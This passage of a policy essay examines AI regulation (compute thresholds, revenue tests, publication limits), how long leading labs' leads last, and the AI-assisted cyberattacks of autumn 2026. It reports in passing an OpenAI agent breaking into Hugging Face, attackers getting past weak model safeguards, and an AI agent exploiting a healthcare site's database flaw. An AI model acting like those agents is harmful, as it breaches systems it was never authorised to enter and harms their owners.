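Capability tests would measure the danger itself. The AI Act already moves toward this approach by treating its 10^25 FLOP threshold as only a presumption of systemic risk. A developer can argue that its model poses no such risk, and the Commission can designate a smaller model that does. But a regulator knows a planned run's compute in advance and can test the model only once it exists. Testing also takes money and staff. The EU's evaluation unit had 36 people when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). METR's investigation of how an OpenAI agent broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, used $400,000 worth of tokens, which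 OpenAI paid for. California plans to certify independent verifiers by 2028 (Stan, 2026, *California is deciding who may verify AI*). As of October 2026, the Commission had not asked for formal technical standards for general-purpose models.

A regulator could instead target companies, whatever the size of their models. This would remove the incentive to keep a run just under the threshold, and it would cover a company's experiments, its distilled models and the systems it uses only internally. SB 53 does this in part through its revenue test. But revenue is a poor measure of danger, because a laboratory can raise billions from investors before it sells anything. To meet opponents' concerns, the Assembly's version of the bill raised the cut-off from $100 million to $500 million. California's November proposal avoids the problem by setting baseline standards for every AI company, which would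 put new costs on the small developers that the revenue test was meant to spare. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment, lists the choice of which companies to regulate among the decisions that will shape California's policy for years. No domestic rule of this kind reaches a foreign developer that releases its weights and has no business in the state.

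Limiting publication would directly restrict the spread of algorithms. Sanderson and colleagues want oversight to include ways of anticipating and possibly guiding algorithmic research, but they do not call for secrecy. US export rules generally exclude published technology, so a limit would have to apply before publication. It would also be hard to enforce, since a valuable method can be short enough to pass on in conversation. American limits might mainly hurt American researchers, because some of the most detailed papers now come from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot. They would also make it harder for outsiders to check safety claims. The US government has now dropped its only control on model weights, even though such a control is much easier to define than one on ideas.

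The last remedy is to prepare during the time before followers get the capability. Heim and Pilz want leading developers to warn governments early, share what they find and build defences with their stronger models, for example by finding security flaws before weaker models can exploit them. How much can be done depends on how long the lead lasts, and the approach fails where attack is much easier than defence. Heim and Pilz suggest that biotechnology may be such a field, and they want governments to prepare tighter controls on compute for such cases. But they also point out that specialised models that predict how a virus interacts with its host could help someone make a weapon without much training compute. Neither a chip rule nor a FLOP threshold would stop anyone from training such a model.

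## How long a lead lasts

A lead provides the time needed to slow down and make a system safer, or to prepare for a dangerous capability. An AI company ahead of its closest rival can use part of its *margin* for safety work and still come first. Everyone else can prepare during the interval between a capability's first appearance and the day when almost anybody can get it. Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls this interval an *adaptation buffer* in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*.

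The margin and the buffer can differ a lot in length. If a rival catches up but keeps its model closed, the leader's margin ends but the buffer doesn't, because criminals can't download the model. If the rival publishes its weights, the buffer ends too. The buffer runs out whether or not anyone uses it. A company also uses up its margin by pausing, though more slowly than the lag suggests if its followers learn mostly from it, as in Gan's model.

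### The lead times in two well-known forecasts

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the essay series *Situational Awareness* (2024) that having a two-year American lead over China instead of a two-month one could make all the difference to safety, and that two months would leave no margin. Both figures are scenarios rather than measurements. The two-year lead depends on American laboratories keeping their methods secret, which Aschenbrenner considers as valuable as having a computing cluster 10 to 100 times larger. The two-month lead is the danger if those methods leak. Aschenbrenner also extrapolates roughly tenfold annual growth in effective compute. At that rate, a two-year lead is a hundredfold advantage and a two-month lead is about 1.5-fold.

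In *AI 2027* (2025), a month-by-month scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a fictional Chinese company trails a fictional American one by about six months in mid-2026, mainly because it has less compute. That gap is within the range that researchers measured in 2026. Early in 2027 Chinese spies steal the American company's weights, and by autumn the lead is down to two months, which becomes an argument against slowing down. The two-month lead therefore depends on a theft that the forecasters judged plausible and on their guesses about how much AI would speed up research on each side.

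### Turning months into compute

A lag in months corresponds to a ratio of effective compute if the follower's effective compute grows as fast as the leader's. If the frontier grows by a factor *g* a year, a lag of *m* months means a ratio of

*R* = *g*^(*m*/12), or equivalently *m* = 12 × ln *R* / ln *g*

Historically, training compute at the frontier has grown about fivefold a year and algorithms have improved about 2.8-fold, so *g* is 14. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute that grows at the same rate should then trail by 10.5 months. But Epoch AI's 2025 figure for the average lag of open-weight models was 3.5 months, which implies that the leader has only 2.2 times the follower's effective compute.

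More recent growth rates change the calculation. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's GPT-4 (March 2023) took 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and xAI's Grok 4 (July 2025) about 5 × 10^26, though the Grok figure is speculative. These estimates imply that training compute grew 3.9-fold a year. For algorithms, the table compares the historical rate with Ho's tenfold best guess and the two ends of its interval.

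| Compute growth per year | Algorithmic gain per year | Lag from a tenfold gap | Ratio implied by a 3.5-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5-fold | 2.8-fold | 10.5 months | 2.2 |
| 3.9-fold | 2-fold | 13.4 months | 1.8 |
| 3.9-fold | 2.8-fold | 11.5 months | 2.0 |
| 3.9-fold | 10-fold | 7.5 months | 2.9 |
| 3.9-fold | 50-fold | 5.2 months | 4.7 |

Even at the fastest rate, a tenfold gap should produce a longer lag than 3.5 months.

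### Why a tenfold gap in spending looks like a twofold one

Part of the answer may be that the lag is longer than it seems. The independent analysis found lags of eight to ten months on private tests, which at 14-fold annual growth imply a ratio of about six to nine. If those tests are more reliable, there is little left to explain.

If the public index is right, something must account for a factor of four to five. Distillation alone could be enough if Epoch AI's guess about it is right. Some followers may also have more chips than outsiders count, because they can smuggle them or rent them abroad. Lags counted from release dates also leave out the time the leader had the model before release. In the earlier example with hypothetical delays, correcting for this raises the ratio implied by Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag from 1.6 to 2.9.

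The result also depends on the choice of leader. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored 148.2 on Epoch's index, slightly above Grok 4's 147.4, after a training run about 86 times smaller. It came out six and a half months later, which at 14-fold growth a year explains a factor of only about four. Epoch thinks Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so the remaining twentyfold difference may be due more to xAI's methods than to Moonshot's.

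Followers may not be keeping pace, either. By Epoch's estimates, Kimi K2.5 in January 2026 took only about one and a half times as much compute as DeepSeek's updated R1 in May 2025. If followers' runs keep growing that slowly, their lag should lengthen unless they copy more. Tang Jie, Z.ai's chief executive, has said that the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening. Epoch thinks it is unlikely to narrow much within two or three years, because American companies are building data centres with millions of chips while export controls limit Chinese companies' access to them.

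### AI that speeds up its owner's research

A leader that uses its best models to do research could pull away even if its compute advantage stayed the same. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. Agents were doing 3.1 workdays for every human workday, but eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this measures how much work people hand over, not how many researchers the agents could replace.

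In a second post, *Research acceleration*, from November, OpenAI reports that agents working without help finished 46% of the tasks that would take a researcher two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that they succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of the work on code that serves trained models. These figures don't measure how much faster OpenAI's algorithms are improving. OpenAI expects overall progress to speed up less than such measures, because research has many bottlenecks and people still decide which ideas to pursue.

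Suppose that AI doubles the speed of the leader's algorithmic progress, from 2.8-fold to 7.8-fold a year, while a follower stays at 2.8-fold and both increase their compute fivefold a year. A lag of 3.5 months would grow to about six months after one year and nine after two, and the leader's effective compute would go from 2.2 times the follower's to 17 times over the two years. If the follower got the same speed-up, the ratio would stay at 2.2 and the lag would shrink to two and a half months, because both would be moving faster.

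Followers can buy some of this acceleration, since the leaders sell coding agents to the public. They can't buy the models that leaders keep for themselves, and heavy use is expensive. OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest users up to $23,000. At 250 working days, the median comes to $600,000 a year, which is three to six times what DeepSeek pays a junior researcher. Followers would have to pay those list prices, whereas OpenAI pays only its running costs. A near follower could afford this for a small team, but few university groups could. In April 2026 Epoch judged that AI was speeding up research noticeably, though not decisively, and expected the effect to become much larger within a few years.

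### Secrecy, theft and released weights

Leaders can also extend their lead by keeping new models internal, so that followers can copy only the latest model on sale. Keeping methods secret helps too, though this is harder for a company that sells products than for an intelligence agency.

Outsiders can't prepare for a capability they don't know about. If a company holds back a strong hacking model for six months and tells nobody, its margin grows, but defenders gain nothing unless they could have predicted the capability anyway. They gain most when the company restricts the model and warns them, as Anthropic did when it gave selected defenders Mythos Preview.

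Theft would shorten the margin and, if the thief shared the weights, the buffer too. Nobody can estimate how likely theft is from the public record, because a thief has no reason to announce it. Decisions to release weights are easier to observe, but they change quickly. In July 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay in favour of open models. By April 2026 the company reportedly planned to keep its next model closed at first, with open versions to follow "eventually". Baidu went the other way and opened its ERNIE 4.5 model, citing DeepSeek's success. The length of the buffer can therefore depend on the choices of a few executives.

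AI tools can also supply skill that an attacker lacks. Schneier observes in *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* that any doctor could poison someone without leaving a trace, but doctors who murder are rare because their long training also teaches an ethical code. An AI adviser gives people the ability without the training. Schneier doesn't expect the large companies' safeguards to solve this in the long run, because smaller open models can run on people's own computers.

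### What to do with an adaptation buffer

Toner's essay responds to a proposal by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang to keep dangerous AI away from malicious users indefinitely by tracking chips, guarding weights and building safeguards into models. Toner argues that this can't work for long, because the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. Nuclear controls would face the same problem if a bomb needed less uranium each year, until the traces in ordinary soil were enough to build one and inspectors had to watch everyone with a large plot of land. Controls on the most advanced systems are more realistic, because those systems still need enormous computing clusters.

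Toner estimates that it often takes only a couple of years before a high-end gaming laptop can do what once needed a world-class cluster. The lag of roughly ten months for Qwen 3.5 Flash suggests that this estimate may be too long.

Toner wants to lengthen the buffer. It would start earlier with better forecasts and end later if there were short delays before powerful weights became public. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, similarly urge governments to reduce the harm from a given level of diffusion, because controlling who has a capability becomes harder as the number of developers grows.

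Forecasts matter most where defences take years to build. For biology, Toner suggests stockpiling protective equipment, screening orders for synthetic DNA and developing a universal flu vaccine. A few extra months before a model's release would hardly help develop a vaccine. Toner judged that the buffer for AI that helps novices make known pathogens had already begun, partly because OpenAI had described its models as "on the cusp" of giving such help.

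Toner is pessimistic about this approach if several new threats arrive within a few years. She also warns that somebody may find a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, in which case defenders would get no warning from the release of a new model.

### The cyberattacks of autumn 2026

On 24 November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September. According to *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), attackers connect programs written for authorised security testing to cheap open models or to illegally resold access to closed ones. These programs let an AI model search a target and try one attack after another. The most prominent, Artex, was reportedly behind an October break-in at the European Commission.

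Attackers use older models such as DeepSeek's, whose safeguards are easy to overcome, according to Eric Loui of the security company CrowdStrike (Johnson, 2026, *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks*). In an attack on a healthcare organisation in Argentina, the attacker only named the target and asked an AI agent for a way in. Ninety minutes later, the agent had found and exploited a flaw in how the site handled database queries.

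Whether defenders had enough time depends on when one starts counting:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | The NCSC forecasts that by 2027 AI tools will increase attacks on systems without the latest security fixes |
| April 2026 | Anthropic gives selected defenders Mythos Preview |
| June 2026 | The Five Eyes intelligence alliance warns of a transformation within months |
| August 2026 | GLM-5.3, an open-weight model with similar hacking abilities, is in use |
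| September 2026 | The rise in attacks begins, by the NCSC's later account |

The buffer is about five months, counting from Mythos Preview, but the attackers did not need a model that strong. The NCSC found that they exploited only known weaknesses, and sixteen months earlier it had forecast the ability to do so at scale.

Software makers used the time well. Martin (2026), in *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months*, reports that big suppliers were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update, and that Linux kernel developers fixed more than a thousand in one month. The organisations that run the software did worse. The Record reported that the NCSC's technology chief, Ollie Whitehouse, had urged them to prepare for a "patch wave", yet the agency said good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. A longer buffer might not have helped these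 organisations much, since many had tolerated the weaknesses for years. The NCSC's evidence is also one-sided, because organisations report break-ins but seldom failed attacks.

Installing fixes quickly has its own risks, and American policymakers spent part of the autumn on outages that hasty patching seems to have helped cause. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) summarises an argument by the NCSC's David Chismon for why better AI may not rescue defenders. An attacking program gets a clear signal when it succeeds, and a failed attempt does the attacker little harm. A defensive program often gets no clear sign of success, and a mistake can shut down the business it protects, so a person has to weigh each step. This weakens Heim and Pilz's hope that leaders can protect everyone with stronger models. AI is very well suited to finding flaws, but changing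 live systems still takes people. Some security companies are already turning clients away for lack of staff and capacity, although others dispute that the problem is general (Kobie, 2026, *Security companies are turning away would-be clients because they lack the capacity*).

The rise also took time to notice. On 22 September, and again on 3 November, press reports said that experts had not yet seen attacks increase in line with the large number of newly found flaws. Three weeks after the second report, the NCSC dated the rise to September. The statements may refer to different kinds of attack, but a government that waits for clear evidence of misuse could easily act two months late.

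On 1 December the NCSC warned of a further jump in AI hacking ability. Two AI models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI has built, a simulated network with no deliberately planted flaw, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026). If open-weight models trail by four to seven months, as AISI's earlier hacking tests found, anyone could download a model with this ability between April and July 2027. In the meantime, the NCSC advises connecting fewer systems to the internet and installing security fixes within hours.
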